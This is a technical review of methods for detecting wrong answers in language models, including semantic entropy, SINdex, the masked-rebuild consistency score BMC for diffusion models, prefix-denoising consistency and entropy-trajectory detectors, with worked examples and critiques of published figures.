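Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used two-way entailment to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same and computes the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy. Tong and colleagues later did the same with reworded questions. The original version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in a group to get the group's probability. A later version by Farquhar and colleagues uses the group's share of the sampled answers instead, so it works without token probabilities.

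Suppose a model answers the duck problem ten times. Seven answers say $18, two say $20 and one says $26.

| Group | Share of answers, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| $18 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| $20 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| $26 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.802 |

Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would each have a share of 0.1, and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.303. The extra 1.501 comes entirely from wording differences within the $18 and $20 groups. Grouping removes it, so seven wordings of "$18" count the same as one wording repeated seven times.

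If all ten answers are $18, worded differently, the entropy without grouping is 2.303, as high as if the model had given ten different amounts. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, is 0 because the answers agree, though they could all be wrong.

A mistake in grouping changes the score. In the planet example, the correct groups have three, two and one members, and their entropy is 1.01. Dividing the same six answers into five groups raises the entropy to 1.56, which makes the model look less certain than it was.

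### SINdex

Abdaljalil and colleagues replaced entailment with embeddings to make grouping faster. SINdex, short for Semantic Inconsistency Index, joins each answer to the question, computes an embedding of the combined text and merges groups whose average similarity is at least 0.95. It then adjusts the entropy for how alike the answers in each group are:

SINdex = −Σ p′ᵢ log p′ᵢ, with p′ᵢ = pᵢ × (average cosine similarity within group i).

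The formula doesn't define the average similarity for a group with one member, because there is no pair to compare. If that value is set to 1, and the $18 and $20 groups have average similarities of 0.98 and 0.97, the score for the ten duck answers is 0.807, almost the same as the semantic entropy of 0.802.

SINdex can fall when the answers within groups become less similar, although Abdaljalil and colleagues state that it always rises. For example, ten answers in five groups of two have an entropy of 1.609, and SINdex equals this when the average similarity in each group is 1. If that similarity drops to 0.95, SINdex falls to 1.578. This happens because SINdex multiplies each group's share of the answers, p, by the group's average similarity. When a share is already below about 0.37, shrinking it makes −p log p smaller.

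SINdex's speed advantage is clearer. With 200 answers to a question, it grouped them 60 times as fast as entailment did. It also had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, by 0.02 to 0.09, in all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions.

Those gains are hard to interpret because the researchers used the same embedding model to group answers and to decide which were right. They counted an answer as correct only if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded 0.95. Any weakness in that model could therefore affect both the detector and the labels used to test it. Abdaljalil and colleagues caution that the method may not work for mathematics or code.

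### Why similarity misses changed numbers

Two texts can have similar embeddings even when one contains a wrong number. Ruan and colleagues give a hypothetical similarity of about 0.85 for "The answer is 18 dollars" and "The answer is 81 dollars". SINdex's cutoff of 0.95 would separate two texts with that score, but it would also reject the valid rewording about the eggs, which has a similarity of 0.93.

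In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 synthetic finance questions. Each question had two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer might give Alice's stake as 20% and the other as 5%. A model got a question right if its embedding of the question was closer to that of the correct answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

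Accuracy averaged 54% across the models and 18 ways of writing the numbers. MiniLM-L6, which BMC and SINdex use, scored 50.6% on the original set of whole numbers and at most 52.5% in any format. NV-Embed-v2, which is built on a large language model, reached 74.2% with numbers such as 0.8 but only 49.1% with four-digit whole numbers. Writing numbers as words helped most models slightly.

This task is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because the embedding also has to show which side of a threshold the number falls on. In another experiment, closer to what a consistency check does, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholding, using the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and compared neighbouring copies with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The similarities were close to 1. The numbers were easier to tell apart without the sentence around them, which suggests that the shared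 words had obscured the differences between them.

If embedding similarity is 0.93 for a valid rewording and almost 1 for a sentence with a wrong number, no cutoff can accept the first and reject the second. A check that uses embeddings therefore also has to compare the final answers or the numbers directly.

Entailment models have struggled with numbers too. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) found that none of the models they tested beat chance on numerical reasoning. False "entailment" verdicts made up 78.3% of the errors, which the researchers attribute to the large overlap in wording. This is the dangerous kind of error for a consistency check because it lets a changed number pass.

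*EQUATE* (2019) tested an early GPT model on pairs of news sentences in which the first entailed the second. Changing a number in the second sentence, such as the death toll of a crash, turned the pair into a contradiction. Accuracy fell from 72% on the original pairs to 51% on the altered ones. A consistency check based on two-way entailment would still have caught the changes in about 43% of the altered pairs the model got wrong, because the model labeled those pairs "neutral", which counts as a difference in meaning.

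*LoNLI* (2021) found that all the entailment models it tested had trouble with addition and subtraction. Its percentages are too old to apply to current models, but a user who relies on an entailment model should still test it on sentence pairs with altered numbers.

### When confidence depends on the wording

Matta and colleagues propose that a confidence score shouldn't change when someone merely rewords the question or the answer. If c(x, y) is the confidence that y is the right answer to question x, then

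c(x, y) = c(x′, y) and c(x, y) = c(x, y′)

whenever x′ means the same as x, and y′ the same as y.

They tested this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of confidence score. One scored each answer by the share of 16 sampled answers that had the same meaning. This score automatically satisfies the rule for reworded answers, because answers with the same meaning get the same share. Other scores didn't satisfy it, such as the model's stated confidence, which could differ greatly between answers that the model treated as equivalent.

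The share of matching answers changed by 0.163 on average between two versions of a factual question, so rewording was a problem even for this measure. Stated confidence changed by only about 0.025, but this is weak evidence of consistency because nearly all its values were extreme and had little room to differ.

Some of the 0.163 may be due to chance. If a model gives one answer half the time and scatters the rest over many others, two batches of 16 answers to the same question will differ by about 0.14 on average. But chance doesn't explain all the results. In a test of six models, the average spread between rewordings rose from 0.438 to 0.508 as the number of samples grew from 4 to 16, whereas a spread due only to sampling noise should have shrunk.

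Across nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the average spread ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.163, because they cover about six rewordings per fact instead of two, and a larger set tends to have a wider range. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its spread only slightly, from 0.498 to 0.488.

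The measure can also miss a changed answer, because it compares only the model's highest confidence under each wording. A model that was 90% confident in "Paris" under one wording and 90% confident in "Lyon" under another would show no change. A user should therefore compare the answers as well as the confidence scores.

### Valid answers marked wrong in tests

Many researchers who test detectors have labeled answers as right or wrong by matching words. If this method labels a valid rewording as wrong, a detector gets credit for flagging it.

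A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If the sequence has L words, the reference has m and the answer has n, the score is

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (m + n).

Researchers often label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. For example, a question might ask who plays Aurora in *Maleficent*, with "Elle Fanning" as the reference answer.

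| Answer | ROUGE-L | Label | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The actress who plays Aurora in the film Maleficent is Elle Fanning" | 4/14 = 0.29 | Wrong | Yes |
| "Dakota Fanning" | 2/4 = 0.50 | Right | No |

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check 200 answers from a Mistral model. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE had labelled wrong were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini used as a judge. Both methods caught about 96% of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers.

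They then retested several detectors using the judge's labels instead. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. Eigenscore measures how consistent the model's internal representations are across several answers.

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

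Janiak and colleagues report that the score for perplexity fell by 45.9%, the largest fall they found. They calculated this as a percentage of the lower score; as a percentage of the original score, 0.852, the fall is about 31%. However, for a Llama model, the average AUROC of semantic entropy over three sets of questions rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760.

Switching to a measure based on embeddings didn't fix the labels. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, agreed with the judge less than ROUGE did. SINdex's labels also depended on embeddings, which is another reason for caution about its results.

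Answer length explains part of the distortion. ROUGE gives long answers low scores even when they are right, so a detector that mostly responds to length will appear to find errors. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

Answers the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer, so length alone was a strong baseline. The next table gives average AUROCs over three sets of questions. The figures for Mistral differ from those above because each prompt here included five worked examples.

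| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, grouping ten answers by meaning was only 0.019 better than averaging their lengths. A new detector should therefore outperform average answer length before anyone credits it with recognizing meaning.

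Length is an unreliable signal, though, because it depends on the instructions. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When they asked for long answers, right and wrong answers had almost the same average length, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%.

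## How are the checks combined in one score, and how well does it work?

BMC combines the scores for final answers, numbers and meaning with three others. Ruan and colleagues report that BMC separates right answers from wrong ones better than confidence or repeated sampling on all four of their question sets. However, adding the scores with equal weights works hardly better than checking the final answer alone. The improvement depends on tuning the weights, and Ruan and colleagues don't say what data they used for this.

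### From an answer to a score

BMC takes these steps:

1. The model writes an answer, for example in 1,024 steps.
2. BMC hides each token of the answer with a probability of 90%, so a 60-token answer keeps about six tokens.
3. The model fills in the gaps in 16 steps, using the question and the surviving tokens.
4. BMC compares the rebuilt answer with the original on six measures.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random masks, for four rebuilt answers in all.
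6. It combines the measures in a weighted sum, S = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₆s₆, where each s is a measure and each λ its weight.

Three of the measures are final answer match, number retention and semantic similarity. Two others compare spelling: the share of hidden tokens that the model restored exactly, and the character-by-character similarity of the two texts. The sixth is the model's average confidence while rebuilding the hidden tokens, which doesn't compare the texts.

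The four rebuilds take 64 steps, which adds about 6% to the steps needed to write the answer. Writing ten full answers and comparing them would take 10,240 steps.

Repeating the process also limits the effect of an unlucky mask. If the answer states its total only once, that figure stays visible in 10% of masks, and the model can copy it even if it is wrong. The figure has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of staying visible in at least one of four masks, but is very unlikely to stay visible in all four.

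In one example from Ruan and colleagues, a correct solution to the problem about Janet's ducks scored 0.979 because the model restored the eggs, the 16 and the $18 from the few words left. In another, about Jen's pay, the model answered $268 instead of $310, then rebuilt the figure as $278, and its original answer scored 0.226. The rebuild exposed the error, and the researchers describe it as the model moving towards a valid solution, but $278 is also wrong.

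The weights matter because most of the measures barely change when the total is wrong. The next table compares two possible rebuilds of a correct answer. The component scores are invented, except for the 0.30 and 0.93 for the valid rewording, which are the paper's estimates for the egg-selling sentences.

| Measure | Valid rewording | Same wording, wrong total |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens | 0.30 | 0.95 |
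| Characters | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Number retention | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Final answer match | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Total with half the weight on the final answer | 0.87 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, the two rebuilds get almost the same score, because the wrong one's familiar wording makes up for most of the points it loses on the final answer. Giving the final answer half of the total weight separates them clearly.

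### Why a right answer might be easier to rebuild

The parts of a correct solution support each other. For example, if Janet sells 9 eggs at $2 each, the $18 she earns can be worked out from the number of eggs and the price, and the number of eggs can be worked out from the $18 and the price. A wrong solution contains at least one part that doesn't follow from the rest, so a model asked to fill in that part may write something different.

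Ruan and colleagues express this idea geometrically, treating each text as a point in space and calling the set of valid solutions a manifold. In their account, valid solutions are stable points, so if masking disturbs one, the model returns to it. Wrong answers lie away from the manifold, and rebuilding moves them.

Let T(z) be the average result of masking and rebuilding a text z, and let z* be the valid solution nearest to the first output z₀. The argument assumes that rebuilding leaves valid solutions unchanged, so T(z*) = z*. It also assumes that rebuilding is a contraction near them, which means that it brings any two nearby points closer together:

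‖T(u) − T(v)‖ ≤ κ‖u − v‖, with κ < 1.

The distance from z₀ to z* can't be longer than a detour through T(z₀), so

‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₀ − T(z₀)‖ + ‖T(z₀) − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₀ − T(z₀)‖ + κ‖z₀ − z*‖.

Collecting the terms in ‖z₀ − z*‖ gives the bound:

‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₀ − T(z₀)‖ / (1 − κ).

If rebuilding moves an answer by 2 units and κ is 0.5, a valid solution lies within 4 units. If κ is 0.95, the bound grows to 40 units and is much less informative. Ruan and colleagues did not measure κ directly.

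The contraction assumption also rules out the most worrying case, a wrong answer w near z* that the model rebuilds perfectly every time. Rebuilding would leave both points where they are, but the assumption requires the distance between them to shrink. The bound therefore can't show that stable errors are rare, because it holds only where there aren't any. Taken literally, the assumption also rules out two nearby, stable wordings of the same correct solution, although the theory requires the manifold to contain many such wordings.

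Finally, the bound concerns how far the average rebuild moves in space, while BMC adds up six similarity scores. The paper's appendix describes its theoretical results as motivation for the method, not as "strict formal guarantees for deployed models". This is fair, but elsewhere the paper calls the bound a guarantee.

### When the score is a likelihood estimate

The general definition of BMC leaves open how to measure the difference between the original and the rebuilt text:

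R(x₀) = −E[D(x₀, x̂₀)],

where D is any measure of difference and E is the average over random masks and over different amounts of masking. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the model's predictions with a distribution that puts all its probability on the original text. The score then becomes

R(x₀) = average of log p(x₀ | masked x₀) + constant.

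This is the average log-probability that the model gives to the original text when it sees only part of that text. It is closely related to the evidence lower bound, which researchers use to train diffusion models because they can't easily calculate the exact probability of a text. With this choice, BMC is a likelihood-based check and penalizes synonyms as other such checks do. The cross-entropy score is the practical form of this version, and it had an AUROC of only 0.576 on GSM8K.

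If final answer match replaces that measure, the model succeeds whenever its text ends in the same answer, even if it gives the original words a low probability. Every wording that leads to $18 therefore counts. Grouping answers in semantic entropy has a similar effect.

But the score then stops being an estimate of likelihood. Ruan and colleagues argue that semantic similarity preserves a link if texts with similar embeddings also have similar probabilities. They assume that, when the distance between two embeddings is at most ε,

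e^(−Kε) ≤ p(rebuilt text) / p(original text) ≤ e^(Kε)

for some constant K. Numbers make this a weak constraint. The sentences giving $18 and $81, with their similarity of about 0.85, are 0.15 apart if distance is 1 minus the cosine. If the model considers the first 900 times as probable as the second, K must be at least 45. For the valid rewording about the eggs, at a distance of 0.07, the inequality then allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 24.

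BMC and confidence rank answers quite differently. For LLaDA, the rank correlation between them (1 would mean the same order) was 0.301 on GSM8K, 0.251 on MATH, 0.215 on ARC-Challenge and 0.079 on GPQA. The GPQA value is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These low correlations show that BMC measures something other than confidence, but they don't show how well it identifies right answers, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with confidence.

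### Results on questions and code

The table gives AUROCs. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to each token as it wrote, and self-consistency is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

| Model and questions | Confidence | Self-consistency | BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 0.753 | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| LLaDA, MATH | 0.713 | 0.803 | 0.820 |
| LLaDA, ARC-Challenge | 0.550 | 0.735 | 0.777 |
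| LLaDA, GPQA | 0.482 | 0.539 | 0.678 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 0.641 | 0.684 | 0.898 |
| Dream, MATH | 0.522 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Dream, ARC-Challenge | 0.463 | 0.708 | 0.804 |
| Dream, GPQA | 0.468 | 0.527 | 0.605 |

BMC has the highest score in every row. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.570.

For LLaDA, BMC's lead over self-consistency is small on mathematics. The lead of 0.017 in AUROC could be due to chance, since the standard error of an AUROC near 0.82 is about 0.025 on 500 MATH questions. BMC's clearer advantage there is that it gets a similar result with about a tenth of the steps.

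Ruan and colleagues say that BMC's lead grows as questions get harder and right answers become rarer. The MATH result doesn't fit that explanation, because LLaDA gets about a quarter of the questions right on both MATH and GPQA, but BMC's lead is 0.017 on MATH and 0.139 on GPQA. The larger leads are on the two multiple-choice sets, where agreement between fresh answers is weaker evidence.

The self-consistency baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. Its formula uses the vote share of the most common answer, whichever answer is being checked. If nine of ten samples give $18 and the answer being checked is $20, the score is 0.9, even though at most one sample supports $20. The paper doesn't make clear whether its right and wrong labels refer to the most common answer or to a particular one. If they refer to a particular one, the baseline would be at a disadvantage.

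Low temperature is another likely cause of Dream's self-consistency results. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prefix-Denoising Consistency* that people usually run diffusion models at low temperature, where repeated answers are often almost identical. In their tests at a temperature of 0.2, voting over four Dream answers raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 64.1% to 64.2%. At a temperature of 1, it raised accuracy from 41.2% to 50.2%, because the answers varied more. Comparisons of BMC with self-consistency therefore depend on the temperature, but Ruan and colleagues say only that they used each model's standard procedure.

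*The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) suggests that the confidence baseline could also be stronger than 0.753. It reports an AUROC of 0.826 for LLaDA's own confidence on mathematical problems, compared with 0.611 for similar autoregressive models. The difference from 0.753 may come from a different mix of problems or a different way of calculating confidence. The same confidence scores were badly calibrated, with an average gap of about 31 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Recalibration reduced that gap by more than 60% without worsening the ranking.

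BMC gave similar results for two other diffusion models on GSM8K, with AUROCs of 0.858 and 0.853. It did less well on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, BMC scored 0.687, compared with 0.683 for asking the model to judge its own program. On MBPP, it scored 0.662, compared with 0.651 for self-consistency.

These scores leave many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a check with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The share of right answers discarded fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. BMC's best results are between 0.71 and 0.95, and its GPQA results are below 0.71.

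### Dream's figures don't fit its accuracy

Like the AUPR for Dream's confidence on GSM8K, the figures that Ruan and colleagues give for self-consistency (0.498) and self-evaluation (0.401) are too low to fit the model's accuracy of 72.0%. With that share of right answers, even the worst possible ranking, which puts every wrong answer first, has an AUPR of about 0.505.

On ARC-Challenge, the paper's AUPR of 0.855 is instead too high to be consistent with its other results. Dream answered 74.7% of questions correctly, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.463, which together limit the AUPR to about 0.83.

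One explanation is that the error-detection test used different answers from the accuracy test. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, Dream's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 41% to 82%, depending on temperature and maximum length. If the error-detection test included many more wrong answers than usual, some of them may have been unusually easy to detect, such as garbled or unfinished ones. BMC's largest lead over self-consistency is with Dream on GSM8K, where it scored 0.898, and this result is among those that most need repeating.

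### What each comparison contributes

Ruan and colleagues also tested each measure separately on GSM8K, along with several combinations.

| Score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Character similarity | 0.638 | 0.785 |
| Exact tokens | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.659 | 0.796 |
| Confidence while rebuilding | 0.699 | 0.817 |
| Number retention | 0.796 | 0.889 |
| Final answer match | 0.819 | 0.916 |
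| Exact tokens, semantic similarity and confidence | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| The same three and number retention | 0.753 | 0.850 |
| All six, equal weights | 0.821 | 0.901 |
| All six, tuned weights | 0.880 | 0.927 |

Adding measures can make a score worse. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.699, but combining it with exact tokens and semantic similarity lowered this to 0.684. Number retention also did better alone than when combined with those three measures. Weak measures add noise, which can hide a difference that a stronger measure shows.

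With equal weights, all six measures together beat final answer match alone by only 0.002 in AUROC and did worse in AUPR, 0.901 against 0.916. Without tuned weights, checking only the final answer therefore works about as well on these problems.

Tuning the weights raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.880. This large gain is the main evidence that the other measures contain useful information that final answer match lacks. But the researchers don't give the weights or say how they chose them or what data they used to do so. They call the weights "task-specific", so a new kind of question might need new ones. They do say that they used a separate set of GSM8K problems to choose the cutoff above which they accept an answer.

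Choosing weights normally requires answers already marked right or wrong. If the researchers tuned the weights on the test questions, the results are too optimistic. The bias is probably small on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions for six weights. It could be larger on GPQA, where 448 questions and an accuracy of 24.8% leave only about 111 right answers. A score with weights fitted to any marked answers isn't fully unsupervised, although the paper describes BMC that way. A fair test would give the competing methods the same marked answers.

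*Unsure but Certain* (2026), which studies confidence in the same two models, avoids the problem. It fits each method and makes any further choices using only 200 marked prompts, then tests once on 400 others.

The evidence from removing one measure at a time is also unreliable. The paper says that the AUROC falls from 0.889 to 0.753 without final answer match, to 0.821 without number retention, to 0.850 without semantic similarity and to about 0.880 without the minor measures. It cites the component table for these figures, but that table has no rows for removing a single measure. Each figure does appear there with another meaning:

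| Figure quoted for removing | Value | What the component table gives it for |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer match | 0.753 | AUROC of four measures, also without character similarity |
| Number retention | 0.821 | AUROC of all six measures with equal weights |
| Semantic similarity | 0.850 | AUPR of the same four measures |
| Minor measures | 0.880 | AUROC of all six measures with tuned weights |

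These matches suggest a copying error, so the fall from 0.889 to 0.850 is poor evidence that semantic similarity helps BMC. Semantic similarity may still help, since it was slightly better than guessing on its own and in principle protects valid rewordings, but the published table doesn't show the effect of removing it.

### How much to hide and how often to rebuild

The share of hidden tokens has a large effect on GSM8K:

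| Tokens hidden | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.598 |
| 30% | 0.672 |
| 50% | 0.712 |
| 70% | 0.794 |
| 90% | 0.889 |
| 100% | 0.712 |

When most of the answer stays visible, the model can copy its mistakes, so right and wrong answers both stay the same. Hiding more forces it to work out the result again. Ruan and colleagues attribute the fall when 100% is hidden to the loss of anchors, the visible words that keep the model on the original path.

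Another explanation is that the model can't write a good answer from scratch in 16 steps, which is what it has to do when everything is hidden. Ten fresh answers written at full length gave an AUROC of 0.872 on the same problems, so anchors aren't necessary for a good check, though they may be necessary for one that uses little compute. Hiding everything and rebuilding in 1,024 steps would help separate the two explanations.

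The AUROC of 0.598 at 0% is odd. With nothing hidden, the copy should be identical to the original, so every answer should get the same similarity scores. The AUROC should then be 0.5, unless the confidence measure still varies when there are no gaps to fill. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

More rebuilds improve the score's AUROC, from 0.784 with one rebuild to 0.829 with two, 0.889 with four and 0.905 with eight. The researchers chose four because eight would double the number of checking steps. But writing takes far more steps than checking, so eight rebuilds would be worth it for most users, raising the total by only about 6%, from 1,088 steps to 1,152.

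The number of steps per rebuild matters less. The AUROC rose from 0.840 with 4 steps to 0.873 with 16, and then only to 0.879 with 128.

These tests give different results for the standard settings. With 90% of tokens hidden, 16 steps and four rebuilds, the AUROC is 0.889 in two of the tests and 0.873 in the test of step counts. Using only one rebuild in that last test wouldn't explain the lower figure, because the result should then have been 0.784. For the tuned score, the component table gives 0.880 and the main results give 0.893. The range from 0.873 to 0.893 is as wide as BMC's lead over self-consistency for LLaDA on GSM8K, so that lead is uncertain.

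### What the "stable hallucination" rate counts

Ruan and colleagues report that only 0.2% of 8,000 GSM8K solutions fell in what they call the "stable hallucination zone". This figure is not an estimate of how often the model repeats a wrong answer.

They used each solution's six BMC measures to calculate its density and quality. Density is high when many other solutions have similar measures, and quality is the average of the six measures. The zone contains all solutions with a density above 20 and a quality below 0.5, whether or not they are correct.

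Suppose a model wrongly answers $20 to the duck problem and rebuilds the same solution every time. Answer match and number retention are then 1 and the other measures are high, so the answer's quality is close to 1 and it falls outside the zone. The zone can contain only answers that changed a lot when the model rebuilt them, so it excludes stable errors like this one.

The zone is nearly empty partly because none of the measures can exceed 1. A solution with an average of 0.95 can't have any measure below 0.7, so solutions with high averages have to be close together. An average of 0.5 can come from many different combinations, so those solutions can spread out. The limits of the scale therefore explain some of the strong relationship between density and quality (a rank correlation of 0.893). The researchers argue that the two are independent by design, and take the relationship as evidence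 that the model has learned to favour valid reasoning.

Their own acceptance cutoff gives a better idea of how many wrong answers look stable. On the separate GSM8K problems, more than 85% of the answers above the cutoff were right, and more than 80% of right answers were above it. If the true values were exactly 85% and 80%, and 70.5% of all answers were right, about a third of the wrong answers would have scored above the cutoff. The actual share is probably lower, because both percentages are minimums and BMC's AUROC suggests it separates right from wrong answers better than this, but it is likely still far above 0.2%.

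### Right answers with low scores

BMC sometimes gives a low score to a right answer because the reasoning behind it is poor. Besides the mix-up between a single contact lens and a pair, Ruan and colleagues show three such cases:

- A solution contains the nonsensical line "5 − 12 = 5/3 = 2" but ends in the right answer. It scored 0.545.
- A solution goes straight to "180 toys" without writing the step 400 − 20 − 200. It scored 0.378.
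- A solution changes 96 potatoes to 99 and back again. It scored 0.537.

The model's average confidence across the cases was 0.82, so a likelihood-based check would probably have accepted them. BMC therefore has an advantage when the working matters as well as the result.

The toys solution got the lowest score of the four, although it only leaves out a step and contains no false statement (400 − 20 − 200 is 180). BMC may have scored it low because the remaining words gave the model too little information. If so, brief but valid solutions could regularly get low scores.

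Four chosen examples can't show how often a low score indicates flawed reasoning. To measure that, someone would have to read a random sample of right answers with low scores and another with high scores, and count the flawed solutions in each. The researchers instead call a right answer a "spurious success" whenever its score is below the cutoff, which assumes that a low score means flawed reasoning. Every right answer with a low score also counts against BMC in the AUROC, even when its reasoning is wrong.

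### Keeping the start of the answer

Prefix-Denoising Consistency (PDC) also hides part of an answer and has a diffusion model rewrite it, but it keeps the beginning of the answer instead of scattered words. Ichihara and colleagues make three new versions, which keep the first 10%, 50% and 90% of the original. The model rewrites the rest at full length, with one step per hidden position. PDC then compares only the final answers of the three new versions and returns the most common one, without counting the original answer.

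In one example, a skater facing north turns 2,250 degrees to the right. The model first calculated the remainder after full turns as 150 degrees and answered that she faces south. When it rewrote the end of the solution, it calculated 2,250 − 6 × 360 = 90 degrees and correctly answered east. It could correct the mistake because the part of the original solution that was kept ended before the mistake.

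PDC's purpose is to improve answers, but Ichihara and colleagues also counted how often the model repeats itself, which BMC's authors did not. Let R⁺ be the share of right answers that the model repeats and R⁻ the share of wrong answers that it repeats exactly. If a yes-or-no match is the only check, its AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + R⁺ − R⁻) / 2.

The table shows the results of this on GSM8K responses of up to 256 tokens, excluding those with no recognizable answer. In the last two rows, LLaDA wrote its responses in blocks of 32 tokens, from left to right, instead of filling in the whole response at once.

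| Model | Start kept | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated | AUROC from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 10% | 97.8% | 83.5% | 0.57 |
| Dream | 50% | 99.3% | 84.4% | 0.57 |
| LLaDA | 10% | 93.0% | 69.5% | 0.62 |
| LLaDA | 50% | 95.0% | 28.3% | 0.83 |
| LLaDA in blocks | 10% | 97.3% | 70.1% | 0.64 |
| LLaDA in blocks | 50% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 0.56 |

Right answers were more stable than wrong ones in every row, as BMC's theory predicts. But in five of the six rows the model repeated most of its wrong answers, so a match was only weak evidence that an answer was correct. With 90% of the start kept, LLaDA repeated 87.9% of its wrong answers even without blocks, presumably because the part it kept usually contained the mistake.

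Writing in blocks raised LLaDA's accuracy at this length from 60.7% to 74.9% but made the remaining errors harder to catch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, the models repeated at least 85% of their wrong answers when half the start was kept, and the AUROC was never far above 0.5.

Dream's values of 0.57 are far below the 0.898 that Ruan and colleagues report for BMC on the same benchmark. BMC uses more measures and four rebuilds, but much of the difference may come from how each method disturbs the answer. BMC scatters the surviving words and gives the model only 16 steps, which makes the rebuild less predictable. PDC rewrites carefully at low temperature, so the model may follow the same path again.

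Another experiment by Ichihara and colleagues fits this explanation. On 500 MATH problems, with half the start kept and a limit of 128 tokens, Dream normally repeated 74.1% of its wrong answers. When the researchers changed the order in which it filled in blanks, it repeated only 17.5%. It also repeated fewer right answers (64.8% instead of 92.2%), and the accuracy of its first answers fell from 35.8% to 17.6%. The AUROC from the formula still rises from 0.59 to 0.74. A less reliable way of writing answers can therefore make a better check, though some of the extra wrong answers may have been easier to detect.

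PDC improved on the first answer in 14 of 15 cases, which paired each of three models with five sets of questions, and tied in the other. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.7% to 65.9%, and Dream's from 82.0% to 84.1%. With answers of up to 128 tokens, PDC beat a vote over four fresh answers in 13 of the 15 cases. It also needs fewer steps than the vote. When the first answer fills the available length, PDC takes 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.5 times as many steps as generating one answer, while the vote takes 4 times as many.

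Ichihara and colleagues also work out when such a vote helps. They assume that each question has only two possible answers and that the three rewrites are independent. If a rewrite repeats the original answer with probability p, the chance that at least two of the three do so is V(p) = 3p² − 2p³. With a share π of first answers right, the vote changes accuracy by

(1 − π) × [1 − V(R⁻)] − π × [1 − V(R⁺)].

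The first part of the formula is the wrong answers that the vote corrects, and the second is the right answers that it spoils. The vote can lower accuracy even when the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. If the model starts with 90% right, repeats 80% of right answers and repeats 50% of wrong ones, the vote corrects 5% of all answers but spoils 9.4%, so accuracy falls to 85.6%. The formula also overestimates accuracy on questions with many possible answers, because the model may replace one wrong number with another when the question is reworded.

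### Detectors trained on marked answers

A detector can also look for signs of error while the model is writing, without rebuilding anything. At each step, a diffusion model produces a probability distribution for every position, and the distribution's entropy measures how uncertain the model is. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy tends to fall steadily when the answer is right, but often stops falling near the end or rises again when it is wrong.

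At each step, DynHD records the average entropy, the highest value and the average of the highest few, ignoring the padding after a short answer. One part of the detector learns from right answers how these values should change from step to step for a given question. Another learns to recognize wrong answers by how far their values depart from that pattern.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeMTS* that such summaries lose information about how positions affect each other. In some wrong answers, for example, uncertainty about one token spreads to related tokens. DeMTS therefore keeps the entropy of every position at every step, sorts the positions into a few groups and learns how the groups change together.

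The table gives average AUROCs over two sets of factual questions and one of commonsense questions.

| Detector | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.559 | 0.628 |
| DynHD | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| DeMTS | 0.873 | 0.874 |

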